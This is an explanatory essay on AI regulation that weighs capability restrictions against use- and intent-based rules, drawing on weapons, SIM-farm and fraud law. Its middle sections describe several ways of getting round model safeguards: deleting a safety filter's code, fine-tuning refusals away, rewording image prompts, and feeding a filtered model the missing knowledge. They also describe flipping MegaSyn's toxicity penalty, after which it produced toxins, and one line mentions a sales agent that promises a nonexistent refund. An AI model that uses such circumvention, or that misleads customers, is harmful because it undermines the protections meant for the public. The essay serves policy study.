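# Restricting AI Capabilities or Regulating Intent: Lessons from Bans on Weapon Features

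## Two ways to write a rule about a dangerous technology

To stop people from doing harm with a technology, governments can limit the technology itself or regulate what people do with it and why. Weapons law includes both approaches. Some laws ban rifles that have particular parts, and some treaties ban a substance only when someone holds it for a hostile purpose. People who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice. American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for lawmakers. Some of those bills target the companies that build AI models, and others target particular uses, such as making fake sexual images of real people.

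### Where the law can step in

Text-message fraud is a convenient example because Britain has legislated against several steps of the crime. A criminal sends thousands of people a message that seems to come from their bank, and some reply with their account details. To send that many messages cheaply, the criminal may use a SIM farm, a machine that runs many mobile-phone SIM cards at once.

Parliament can define a dangerous technology by what a device can do. According to *The Crime and Policing Bill Explained*, a guide from the technology trade body techUK, the government's bill defined a SIM farm as a device capable of using five or more SIM cards, simultaneously or interchangeably, to make calls or to send and receive messages. The definition doesn't refer to fraud, so an inspector could apply it by counting SIM slots. The bill became law in April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

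Parliament can also base a rule on what the maker knew or intended. Under section 7 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, a person who makes or supplies an article commits an offence if they know it is "designed or adapted" for fraud or intend it for that use. The Act's official explanatory notes give the example of someone who builds devices that make electricity meters malfunction, so that the supplier cannot see how much power the customer has used. An "article" includes programs and data, so software for faking a bank's website could qualify too.

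A rule can also apply at the point of sale. The Home Office's *HO IA 1010 Measures Impacting on Business* describes the planned SIM farm offences as covering supply or possession without a good reason or adequate due diligence. For a seller, due diligence presumably means finding out who the customer is. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, suggest that AI developers could similarly check their users against lists of known scammers and potential terrorists. Such a scheme is usually called vetted access, meaning that the company gives a capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

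Rules can also apply to the person who sends the messages. A regulator could, for example, cap the number of texts that any one customer may send in an hour. The cap would apply equally to a fraudster and a school announcing a snow day, regardless of why they were texting. By contrast, a sender commits fraud by false representation under section 2 of the Fraud Act only if they dishonestly make a false statement, know that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intend to make a gain or to cause someone a loss or the risk of one. The offence does not require a victim to lose any money.

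The law can address a shooting at the same points. In the 1994 assault weapons ban, the US Congress prohibited certain semi-automatic rifles, defined partly by their features. A government can also prosecute a workshop that builds guns for a gang, require a background check on the buyer, or forbid anyone to fire a gun inside city limits. The law of murder depends largely on what the shooter meant to do.

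### Capability, use and intent

A *capability restriction* is a rule or measure that limits what an AI system can do, or who can get a system that can do it. Anderljung and Hazell, who defend such restrictions in some cases, include measures that change which capabilities exist, who has access to them, and what kind of access they have. The term therefore covers removing sexual images from an image generator's training data, and also keeping the capability but refusing to sell it to strangers. The counterpart for physical products is a *feature ban*, which prohibits products with listed physical or technical characteristics.

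A *use-based rule* applies to what someone does with a technology, whatever the technology can do. An *intent-based rule* depends on the user's purpose or the purpose for which a maker designed or sold the product. The same act can break one kind of rule and not the other, though people often treat the two as a single alternative to capability restrictions. British knife law has an example of each. It has long been an offence to carry most knives in public without a good reason, and the prosecution need not prove that the carrier planned to hurt anyone. The 2026 Act adds an offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for anyone who has a knife and intends unlawful violence.

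A rule that depends on the user's purpose does not cover harm caused by carelessness. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence by design. A company that lets an unreliable chatbot give medical advice may hurt more people than a malicious user does. The company would break a suitable use-based rule, but not one that required an intention to harm.

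Curl and Rozenshtein raise a different worry, that rules aimed at users work only after the harm has happened. This seems right for their own examples, such as a viral deepfake that ruins someone's reputation, but it is not true of intent-based rules in general. Section 6 of the Fraud Act makes it an offence to possess an article for use in fraud, punishable by up to five years in prison, so the police can act before anyone has sent a message. Their other worry, that prosecutors have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, is harder to answer.

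Actual statutes combine tests of capability and intent. In the same bill as the SIM farm ban, the government took a nearly opposite approach to the devices that thieves use to unlock and start cars. According to the committee transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), the clause named no specific devices and instead covered any electronic device that a thief could use to steal a vehicle, so that it would also apply to devices nobody has invented yet. Read literally, that might include many laptops. A defence narrows this very broad test of capability, but the accused has to show that they lacked criminal intent, whereas under section 7 of the Fraud Act the prosecution has to prove what the maker knew or intended.

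Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* includes both tests. It allows ministers to create a defence for authorised testers who investigate whether a technology can produce illegal sexual images, since a tester who succeeds might otherwise commit a crime. The testers may examine whether someone has "made or adapted" the technology for creating such material, which concerns the maker's purpose, or whether it "may be used" to create it, which concerns capability. A product can fail the second test even if its maker is innocent.

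### Proxies

Rules often target a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for the danger they are meant to prevent. Speed limits, for example, are meant to prevent crashes, but nobody can directly measure the chance of a crash, so the law sets a maximum speed. That limit is *over-inclusive*, meaning that it prohibits some harmless conduct, such as driving at 75 miles per hour on an empty, dry British motorway, which breaks the 70 limit but endangers almost no one. It is also *under-inclusive*, meaning that it fails to prohibit some harmful conduct, such as driving at 65 in thick fog.

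Britain has a separate offence of dangerous driving, which covers driving far below the standard of a competent and careful driver. It matches the real danger much more closely than a speed limit does. But a court has to judge the driving afterwards, and a driver who wants to stay within the law can't check a speedometer to be sure. Most countries keep both rules, which seems sensible.

Both of these are use-based rules, and a driver can break either without wishing anyone harm. A capability restriction would instead require a device that caps the vehicle's speed, like the limiters that hold heavy lorries in Britain to 56 miles per hour. So the choice between a measurable proxy and a broader judgement is separate from the choice between restricting a technology and regulating its use. Arguments against feature bans are often arguments against bad proxies, which use-based rules can have too.

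The SIM farm definition is both too broad and too narrow. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill (Eleventh sitting) Debate* (2025), the Conservative MP Matt Vickers acknowledged that the machines have legitimate uses in telecoms testing and large communication platforms. Counting SIM cards cannot distinguish a tester from a fraudster, so the offence needs its exception for good reasons. In July 2026 the Home Office published guidance, *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026), that covers both the legitimate uses and the offences.

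Peers in the House of Lords made the opposite complaint in January 2026. They pointed out that the clause then referred to physical SIM cards, while many newer devices have virtual ones built in. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones said he was holding such a device, an iPad with no plastic card. He expected fraudsters to switch to virtual SIMs. A *design-around* is a product changed just enough to fall outside a legal definition while keeping most of its function. Any definition that lists features risks being designed around in this way.

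Precise definitions do make it easier for people to check in advance whether they are complying with a rule. In the same debate, the Conservative peer Lord Davies of Gower objected to powers that would let ministers add devices to the banned list without warning. He argued that nobody should wake up to find that something they lawfully owned the day before is now illegal, and he proposed at least three months' notice. A published list of features meets this demand for advance knowledge better than a standard whose meaning emerges at trial.

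In AI legislation, the equivalent of a speed limit is a threshold for *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a threshold of 10^26 operations to help determine which models it covered. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that this threshold is a poor proxy for danger, though they do not object to proxies in general, since the law uses them "all the time". They would rather regulate large AI developers as companies than regulate particular models or uses.

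### What is different about general-purpose AI

A SIM farm does one thing, while a general-purpose AI model can do many because of how developers build it. They first train the model to predict the next fragment of text in a vast collection of writing, including much of the internet. As it gets better at this, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and styles of argument, because all of them help with prediction. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. The user then chooses the task by typing a request, even if the developer never thought of that task.

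This makes such models *dual-use*, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that the same capacity lets a model write honest marketing copy and phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. Detailed knowledge of virology can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. Some AI products do have a single purpose, such as the nudification tools that the EU has banned, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic sexual image. But a general model usually has no separate harmful part to remove.

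Lawmakers can also intervene at more points with AI than with SIM farms. Curl and Rozenshtein count seven kinds of actor involved in making, distributing or using AI: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application developers, platforms such as online shops and social networks, and end users. They say rules at the early stages are blunter because a chip maker cannot tell a cancer researcher's calculations from a fraudster's. Rules at the later stages can be more precise, but someone then has to monitor how people use the system.

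How much monitoring is possible depends on how users get access to the model. Many people use models that run on a company's servers, where the company can filter requests and answers, check who is asking and close accounts. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Such models are common. According to *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 paper from the think tank CFG, Hugging Face, the main repository for them, held more than 200,000 text-generation models. The developer of an open-weight model can add safeguards before release, but users may be able to remove them. Anderljung and Hazell report that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

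### Why compare AI with weapons

Weapons are a useful comparison because governments have tried both kinds of rule on them, and the record is longer than that of any AI rule so far. Firearms are also dual-use, because people hunt and shoot targets with guns that can also kill a crowd. For bans on lists of features, the record includes the exact wording of the ban, the products manufacturers released in response, and years of figures on deaths.

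The comparison has three important limits, though. The first is that a model's capabilities are harder to see than a weapon's features. A police officer can look at a rifle and see whether it has a folding stock, but nobody can tell from a model's parameters alone whether it could help design a toxin. Evaluators have to give the model tasks and score the results, and they may miss a capability it has.

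The features of a gun also stay mostly fixed after the sale unless its owner modifies it, but an AI system's capabilities can change even when the model doesn't. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the same model can do better on many tasks when it has more computing time for each question, and that connecting it to other software can add abilities. They contrast this with medicines, which manufacturers rarely make more dangerous after shipping them. A regulator who approves an AI system at release therefore knows less about what it will later be able to do than one who approves a pill or a rifle.

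Guns are also harder to copy than software. Every additional rifle needs steel and a factory, so a ban on manufacture slows the supply even when many guns are already in circulation. Once an open-weight model is on the internet, people can copy it at almost no cost, and a later ban can deter law-abiding companies but cannot recall the copies. Curl and Rozenshtein note that chips, unlike algorithms, are finite and hard to share, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 percent of the advanced ones. Restrictions on chips therefore resemble arms control much more closely than restrictions on models do, although a chip is even less closely connected to any particular harm than a SIM card slot is to fraud.

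## The case for restricting capabilities

Anderljung and Hazell, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, would generally prefer to deal with AI misuse much as the police deal with most crime, by finding and punishing it after the fact. But they think this approach fails for some misuses. In those cases, though not as a matter of course, they think it is better for governments to stop people from getting the capability.

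### The Misuse Chain

"Protecting Society from AI Misuse" divides a misuse of AI into stages, together called the *Misuse Chain*. Somebody needs certain capabilities to carry out the misuse. The misuse then causes harm by some route, such as a fake message reaching a victim. Afterwards, other people respond, for instance by prosecuting the sender. Companies and governments can intervene at any stage.

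Restrictions can target capabilities other than AI. A poisoner with an AI-designed toxin still needs the ingredients to make it, and a propagandist with an AI text generator still needs social media accounts that look real. Anderljung and Hazell therefore count ID checks on new accounts, or even a small subscription fee, as restrictions at the capabilities stage. Governments can also restrict what developers need to build a model, as the United States did in October 2022 when it limited exports of AI chips to China.

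At the harm stage, a social network can label AI-generated posts or slow their spread, and an email provider can filter out malicious messages. Such defences can be very effective. The paper cites an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it.

Responses include punishment and rules that give other people a reason to be careful. American law lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges above $50, so banks lose money when their security is poor. Officials can also change their own procedures. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and officials took them seriously until the student confessed. Partly as a result, the US government's comment website now checks that commenters are human.

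Anderljung and Hazell admit that capability restrictions are often blunt compared with these later measures. A criminal might ask a chatbot for the most effective ways to hack a network, but so might a security consultant hired by the network's owner. The developer sees the same words in both cases, while a court would know what the person did with the answer.

Filters on image generators had the same problem. When the paper appeared, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, yet a user could get around a ban on violent images by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. The paper predicted that filters would become more precise. More precise filters would presumably allow the hat and block the horse, but they still couldn't distinguish the consultant from the criminal from one question.

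### When a restriction is worth it

Given these drawbacks, Anderljung and Hazell support restricting a capability only when measures at the later stages don't work well enough, the harm from misuse is large, and the capability can be restricted in a targeted way.

Once a state has nuclear weapons, it is hard to protect against their use. Missile defence is difficult and may make a confrontation more likely, and threatening retaliation risks escalation. So states try to limit who gets the weapons. American chip controls can be explained in a similar way. The US government objects to some of China's uses of AI, such as domestic surveillance, but it has little power to intervene once the Chinese authorities have the chips.

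Harm can be large in two senses. Some products, such as the nudification tool DeepNude, do more harm than good overall, so it hardly matters if a restriction on them is blunt. Other products are valuable overall but could contribute to a disaster. Software for discovering drugs, for example, might help somebody design a poison. The paper argues that this danger justifies spending a lot on a precise restriction that keeps the software available.

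Targeted restrictions exist outside AI. Commercial drones come with "geofences", which make them hover when they reach a forbidden area and otherwise leave the pilot alone. An AI company can similarly look at a customer's behaviour over many requests, since a hundred odd questions may justify an investigation even though one means little. It can also log what its model produces, or add a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern in the text that detection software can recognise, although another AI model may be able to remove it by paraphrasing the text. These measures make misuse easier to trace but don't stop it directly, and honest users lose little apart from some privacy.

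The paper is not entirely clear on whether a restriction must meet all three conditions. Its summary joins them with "and", but its detailed discussion treats each as a factor that strengthens the case. The looser reading fits the examples better. Chip controls, for instance, are not very targeted, because keeping chips out of China prevents their use in hospitals there as well as in surveillance.

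### Comparing the harm prevented with the value lost

Nearly every measure against misuse also gets in the way of some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*, and they propose a formula for it:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio describes the technology before anyone intervenes:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

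A Value Ratio above 1 means that the misuses do more harm than the uses do good. The Targetedness Ratio describes the intervention:

Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The percentages measure how well the intervention distinguishes misuses from legitimate uses. The average effects measure how much it changes the misuses and uses it catches. If a filter refuses a fraudster who then gets the same answer from another company's model, it has had almost no effect on the misuse. Likewise, if it blocks a scientist who gets permission a day later, it has only delayed the work by a day.

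When we multiply everything out, the score is the harm the intervention prevents divided by the legitimate value it destroys, so a score above 1 means it does more good than damage.

The paper defines the Targetedness Ratio in words as the percentage fall in the value of uses divided by the percentage fall in the harm from misuses, which is the inverse of its equation. A more precise filter would get a lower score under the worded definition, so the equation must be the intended one.

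Suppose people use a model legitimately a million times and misuse it 100 times, and each misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The Value Ratio is 100/1,000,000 × 1,000, or 0.1. The developer then adds a filter that blocks 90% of misuses and 1% of legitimate uses. Assuming that blocking a request removes all of its harm or value, the Targetedness Ratio is 90%/1%, or 90, and the score is 0.1 × 90, or 9.

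Misusers then learn to disguise their requests, and the developer widens the filter to keep up. If it now stops 30% of misuses and blocks 5% of uses, the Targetedness Ratio falls to 6 and the score to 0.6, which makes the filter worse than having no filter. The table counts the value of one legitimate use as one unit and adds two other measures for comparison.

| Measure | Misuses stopped | Harm prevented | Uses blocked | Value lost | Score |
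|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New filter | 90 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9 |
| Same filter after misusers adapt | 30 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.6 |
| Total ban | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| Very narrow filter | 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A total ban blocks all uses, harmful and beneficial, so its score equals the Value Ratio. It makes sense only for something like DeepNude, whose harms exceed its benefits.

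The narrow filter has by far the best score, but it fails to stop 90 of the 100 misuses. Its net benefit is 9,900 units, compared with 80,000 for the new filter. A regulator can use the formula to check whether a measure is better than nothing, but a regulator who always picks the highest score will often pick the wrong measure. The formula also leaves out the cost of building and running the filter.

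A bigger problem is that most of the numbers in the formula are unknown. The paper lists better estimates as a task for future research. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the number of misuses so far is zero, and the average harm is a guess that can decide the result. If each misuse were 10,000 times as harmful as a use is valuable, rather than 1,000 times, even the worn-out filter would score 6. This is why people who expect AI to cause disasters are willing to accept quite clumsy restrictions, while people who don't can put their own guess into the same formula and reject them.

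### Poisons and phishing emails

Two of the paper's case studies show how much the case for restricting capabilities depends on the kind of misuse. One involves MegaSyn, a program that invents molecules for use as drugs. It normally rewards molecules likely to have a biological effect and penalises those likely to be toxic. In 2021 two researchers reversed the penalty, essentially by swapping a 1 and a 0, and ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. It produced more than 40,000 toxins, including some it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

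Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions make sense here because the later stages of the chain offer little protection. A poisoner could strike almost anywhere, which makes defence difficult, and a prosecution after the attack comes too late for the victims. They suggest that developers keep such programs on their own servers and block results for any compound above a certain level of toxicity. Scientists who need the blocked results, perhaps to develop an antidote, could apply for approval. Developers could also log each user's requests, which might help the police catch someone who is still planning an attack.

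One objection is that MegaSyn's makers built it from public data and software, so a competent chemist could build another. The authors accept this, but say it still helps to reduce the number of people who can. They also say that controls outside AI probably matter more. The molecules on a list can't kill anyone until someone makes them, so companies that synthesise chemicals could screen their orders, in addition to the existing controls under the Chemical Weapons Convention. I think much of this argument therefore supports restrictions on chemicals rather than on AI models.

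Phishing is much harder to address by restricting capabilities. In *spear phishing*, a criminal tailors a message to one person and makes it appear to come from someone they trust. As early as 2018, researchers built a simple system that sent phishing tweets far faster than a person could, and in a small test its tweets drew clicks at a rate similar to a person's. But a model that refused to write phishing emails would often refuse to write marketing emails too, and a determined criminal could retrain it to stop refusing.

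Anderljung and Hazell still recommend that companies log suspicious requests and investigate customers who keep making them. But they expect more from defences at the receiving end, such as software that detects when a sender's address closely resembles one in the victim's contact list. Such software works whether or not AI wrote the message, which is an advantage because AI text was difficult to detect at the time. A tool that OpenAI released in 2023 caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text.

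### Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

Besides filtering and vetted access, developers can limit a model by removing material from its training data or by training the finished model to refuse certain requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model in September but initially limited the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. Legislators can use a compute threshold to decide which developers must take such precautions.

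Most of these methods work poorly for open-weight models, and refusals are especially fragile. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps of *fine-tuning* (further training on new text). The knowledge is still in the model, so a little training brings it back. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, wanted to know what would happen if the model had never acquired that knowledge.

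The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion *tokens* (fragments of text). They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, they first removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used another AI model to list suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The stricter version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. In a gentler version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

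The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. A model could score 46% on the standard test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with about 25% by guessing randomly. So they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no noticeable decline in general knowledge or common sense.

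In terms of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, this filter seems to do almost no harm to legitimate users, but the general tests left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the dangerous material. The tests therefore don't measure how much the filter would harm virologists, the legitimate users with the most to lose.

The most impressive result is that the filtered models resisted tampering, even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the kind of text that filtering had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best methods applied after training could withstand. One of those methods, *circuit breaking*, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text, but the same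 fine-tuning did not affect the filtered models.

They acknowledge that this result has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run 10,000 steps could probably run more. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on. The researchers who made the test and its accompanying documents reported spending over $200,000, and those documents are fairly harmless. Text that would help someone build a weapon may be harder to collect, though nobody knows how much an attacker would need.

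The filter also fails when the user supplies the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the relevant summary. An attacker could get the same effect by connecting a model to a search engine. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summaries. They point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may not add much. They also see an advantage for companies that run models on their own servers, which could keep the hazardous material in a separate database and connect it only for trusted users.

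Other limits make it hard to say how far the result applies to today's best models. The models tested were small, and weaker than other open models of similar size. The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which are very different from an actual attempt to make a pathogen, and a cleverer attack might have succeeded. They also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the models false biology, but this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

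Filtering seems to suit some dangers much better than others. Other researchers found that removing toxic language from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. If they are right, the method could help with toxins but would do little about phishing, which requires no rare facts and mostly uses the same skill as writing a polite email from a bank.

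### Restrictions on code-breaking

The internet relies on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and passwords. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two new cryptographic attacks its researchers found using AI. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other targets a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

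By December, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to a joint statement (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the findings did not affect the newer *post-quantum* standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They also said they were strengthening safeguards on both their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

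This fits the conditions for a capability restriction fairly well. The potential harm is enormous, and the proper defence, moving everything to post-quantum cryptography, takes time. Even the two companies, which had brought their plans forward by several years, did not expect to finish until the first half of 2027. A restriction could keep criminals from getting hold of the weaknesses while everyone else makes the move.

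The US government apparently wanted to go further. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause this work after they told the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, how fast they were progressing. One fear was that China might steal the results. He could not tell whether every company had complied, but anonymous sources in a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. The same sources said that the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work. The agency also wanted to see any significant findings first.

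Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide how such work happens and who sees the results. He described encryption as something of a special case, so his argument doesn't extend easily to other capabilities.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts part of this argument. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because engineers need time to fix them. But she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has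 a commercial interest in the subject. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument approvingly in their statement, even as they restricted their findings and models.

HAWK is a good example of what could be lost in a pause. AI exposed a weakness in HAWK while it was still a proposal, before anyone depended on it. In July, the programmer Willison (2026) quoted an argument that there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is just now choosing its new ones. If a pause came during the transition, researchers might not find flaws in the new codes until years later, when they would be much more expensive to fix.

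The security researcher Christopher Soghoian thinks the NSA's effort will fail anyway, since foreign companies can do the research that American ones can't. He told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." His objection has some force because Chinese models may be only 90 days behind American ones, according to estimates mentioned by one of the sources in the Geo News report. The same source said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months. If those estimates are right, a Chinese laboratory might find the same weaknesses well before most of the world has changed its cryptography.

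His objection is weaker against restrictions on customers. A criminal gang doesn't have its own frontier model, and it may have to wait until an open-weight one is good enough. Refusing to help the gang could therefore cause a useful delay, even if it does nothing to stop a foreign intelligence agency. The restriction will also stop some honest security researchers from testing the systems they are responsible for, unless the companies give them special access.

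A clearance requirement would be a cruder proxy for intent because it would exclude many foreign experts who work for American AI companies, whatever their intentions. One source told Reuters that some cryptographers might also lose access to their own work once the government classified it.

Secrecy makes all of this hard to judge. Anderljung and Hazell argue that restrictions often work best when people don't know the details, just as speed cameras catch more drivers when the cameras' locations are secret. That is reasonable for a filter that criminals are trying to evade. But VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without making this oversight public, and that its reasons for secrecy are unclear. Outsiders can't estimate what harm such decisions prevented or what benefits they gave up, so they can't tell a filter that scores 9 from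 one that scores 0.6.

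## The case for regulating use and intent

Many people who build or invest in AI think governments should punish anyone who uses it to do harm rather than regulate the models themselves. Matt Perault, who works at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), points out in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that no single law governs how companies build computers, yet somebody who commits a crime with a computer is still liable for it. Similarly, the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, and lawmakers don't create a separate legal regime for making hammers.

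a16z puts money into technology companies, so rules that make AI more expensive to develop could cost it a lot. Martin Casado, who defends the same position in the podcast a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, leads the team there that invests in AI systems and computing infrastructure. This doesn't make them wrong, but Perault's essay gives no figures for the heavy compliance costs it warns about.

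Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the company Answer.AI, made a similar argument when California was considering SB 1047. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), he compared an AI model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser. The makers of such tools can't guarantee that nobody will ever do harm with them. He urged the state to regulate applications of AI instead, especially in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

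Perault relies mainly on existing laws, such as those against fraud, many of which depend on intent. Howard's proposal is closer to use-based rules.

### Harm depends on context

In *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng says he doesn't know how a chatbot asked to help write a product review could tell a real customer from a spammer, even if its developer trained it to be careful. He approves of how the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, banned fake reviews without restricting the developers of the models.

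*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) recommends regulating AI applications and their consequences in most cases. Older AI systems usually did one job, such as scoring loan applications, so a regulator knew roughly what could go wrong. A single general-purpose model may write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code. Parents worry about unsuitable material, lawyers about invented cases and leaked client secrets, and programmers about security holes. A rule for the model itself can't be tailored to these differences, which makes it "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

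The variety of uses is also a problem for use-based rules. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca, that nobody can list everything people will do with a system like ChatGPT. He thought that some of the more extreme risks come from the model itself, and that regulating uses one at a time would fail because new ones would keep appearing.

Perault's answer is reasonable for ordinary crime. Fraud law doesn't list the tools a fraudster might use, so Parliament or Congress doesn't have to update it for each new tool. His answer is weaker for harm that no existing law covers or that nobody intends.

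### What existing law covers

Perault writes that "there are no exceptions in the law for AI". American civil rights law, for example, applies to a landlord who rejects tenants because of their race, whether or not the landlord uses software to do it. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* cites HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Congress passed it before hospitals used algorithms much, but it still limits what an AI tool may do with patients' records. Perault accepts that enforcement may need more money. Prosecutors may need technical training to build cases involving AI, and agencies may need to share what they know.

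Old laws can have gaps, though. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), or Budapest Convention, requires its member countries to outlaw various computer-related acts. According to its explanatory report, traditional forgery laws required a document that people could read by eye, so they didn't apply to stored data. Altering an electronic record could do as much damage as altering a paper contract, and the treaty needed a new offence to cover it. That offence still doesn't refer to particular machines, as Perault would presumably prefer.

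### Guilty minds, criminal tools and encouragement

An intent-based rule can depend on what the user meant to do, what the maker designed a product for, or whether somebody encouraged a crime. The Budapest Convention has an article on each of these.

Article 8, on computer fraud, covers people who cause others to lose property by tampering with data or computer systems, but only if they have a "fraudulent or dishonest intent" to gain from it. The explanatory report contrasts them with people who use software to compare prices on shopping websites, who aren't committing fraud even if a shop loses sales and never agreed to the software's visits.

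A test of intent is harder to apply when software acts with little supervision. If a company's AI sales agent promises a refund that doesn't exist, the customer loses money, but perhaps no human was dishonest. A consumer protection law that doesn't require intent would handle this case better.

Article 6 concerns the maker's design purpose. It criminalizes producing, selling or distributing a device or program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into computers or disrupting them. The drafters settled on "primarily" as a compromise after long debate. They rejected covering only devices designed exclusively for crime, because they thought prosecutors would hardly ever be able to prove it. They also rejected covering every device and relying on the seller's intent alone.

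The prosecution must also prove that the accused intended someone to use the tool for an offence. Someone who carelessly sells a hacking program to a criminal is therefore not guilty under Article 6.

The article exempts tools for the authorised testing or protection of computer systems, since security companies often use the same kinds of program as criminals. The treaty also lets a country limit prosecution for possession to people who have several such tools. According to the explanatory report, the number of tools helps to prove criminal intent. It is therefore a proxy for intent, much as the number of SIM cards is a proxy for danger.

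Article 6 would probably cover a programmer who adapts an open-weight model to break into bank accounts and sells it to thieves. It would not cover the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, even if the chatbot were much better at hacking, because the developer didn't design it primarily for that. According to the explanatory report, the word "primarily" will usually exclude dual-use devices. The article therefore protects honest developers, but it doesn't take into account how dangerous a product is. Some weapons treaties have a related test, the purpose criterion, which depends on why someone holds a substance.

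Article 11 deals with encouragement and covers people who intentionally help with an offence and want it to happen. American copyright law is similar. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court decided a case music companies brought against Cox, an internet provider whose customers were sharing songs illegally. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the court held that a provider is liable if it "actively encourages infringement through specific acts" or if its service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Knowing that customers will break the law isn't enough. Cox won because internet access has many lawful uses, as Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* notes.

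The second part of the court's test is close to the "exclusively" wording that the Budapest drafters thought too narrow. The case was about copyright, and courts may treat AI differently. But if they followed the same reasoning, an AI company that knew some of its customers were fraudsters and did nothing would probably not be liable for the fraud. Making the company log suspicious requests and close accounts would require a law.

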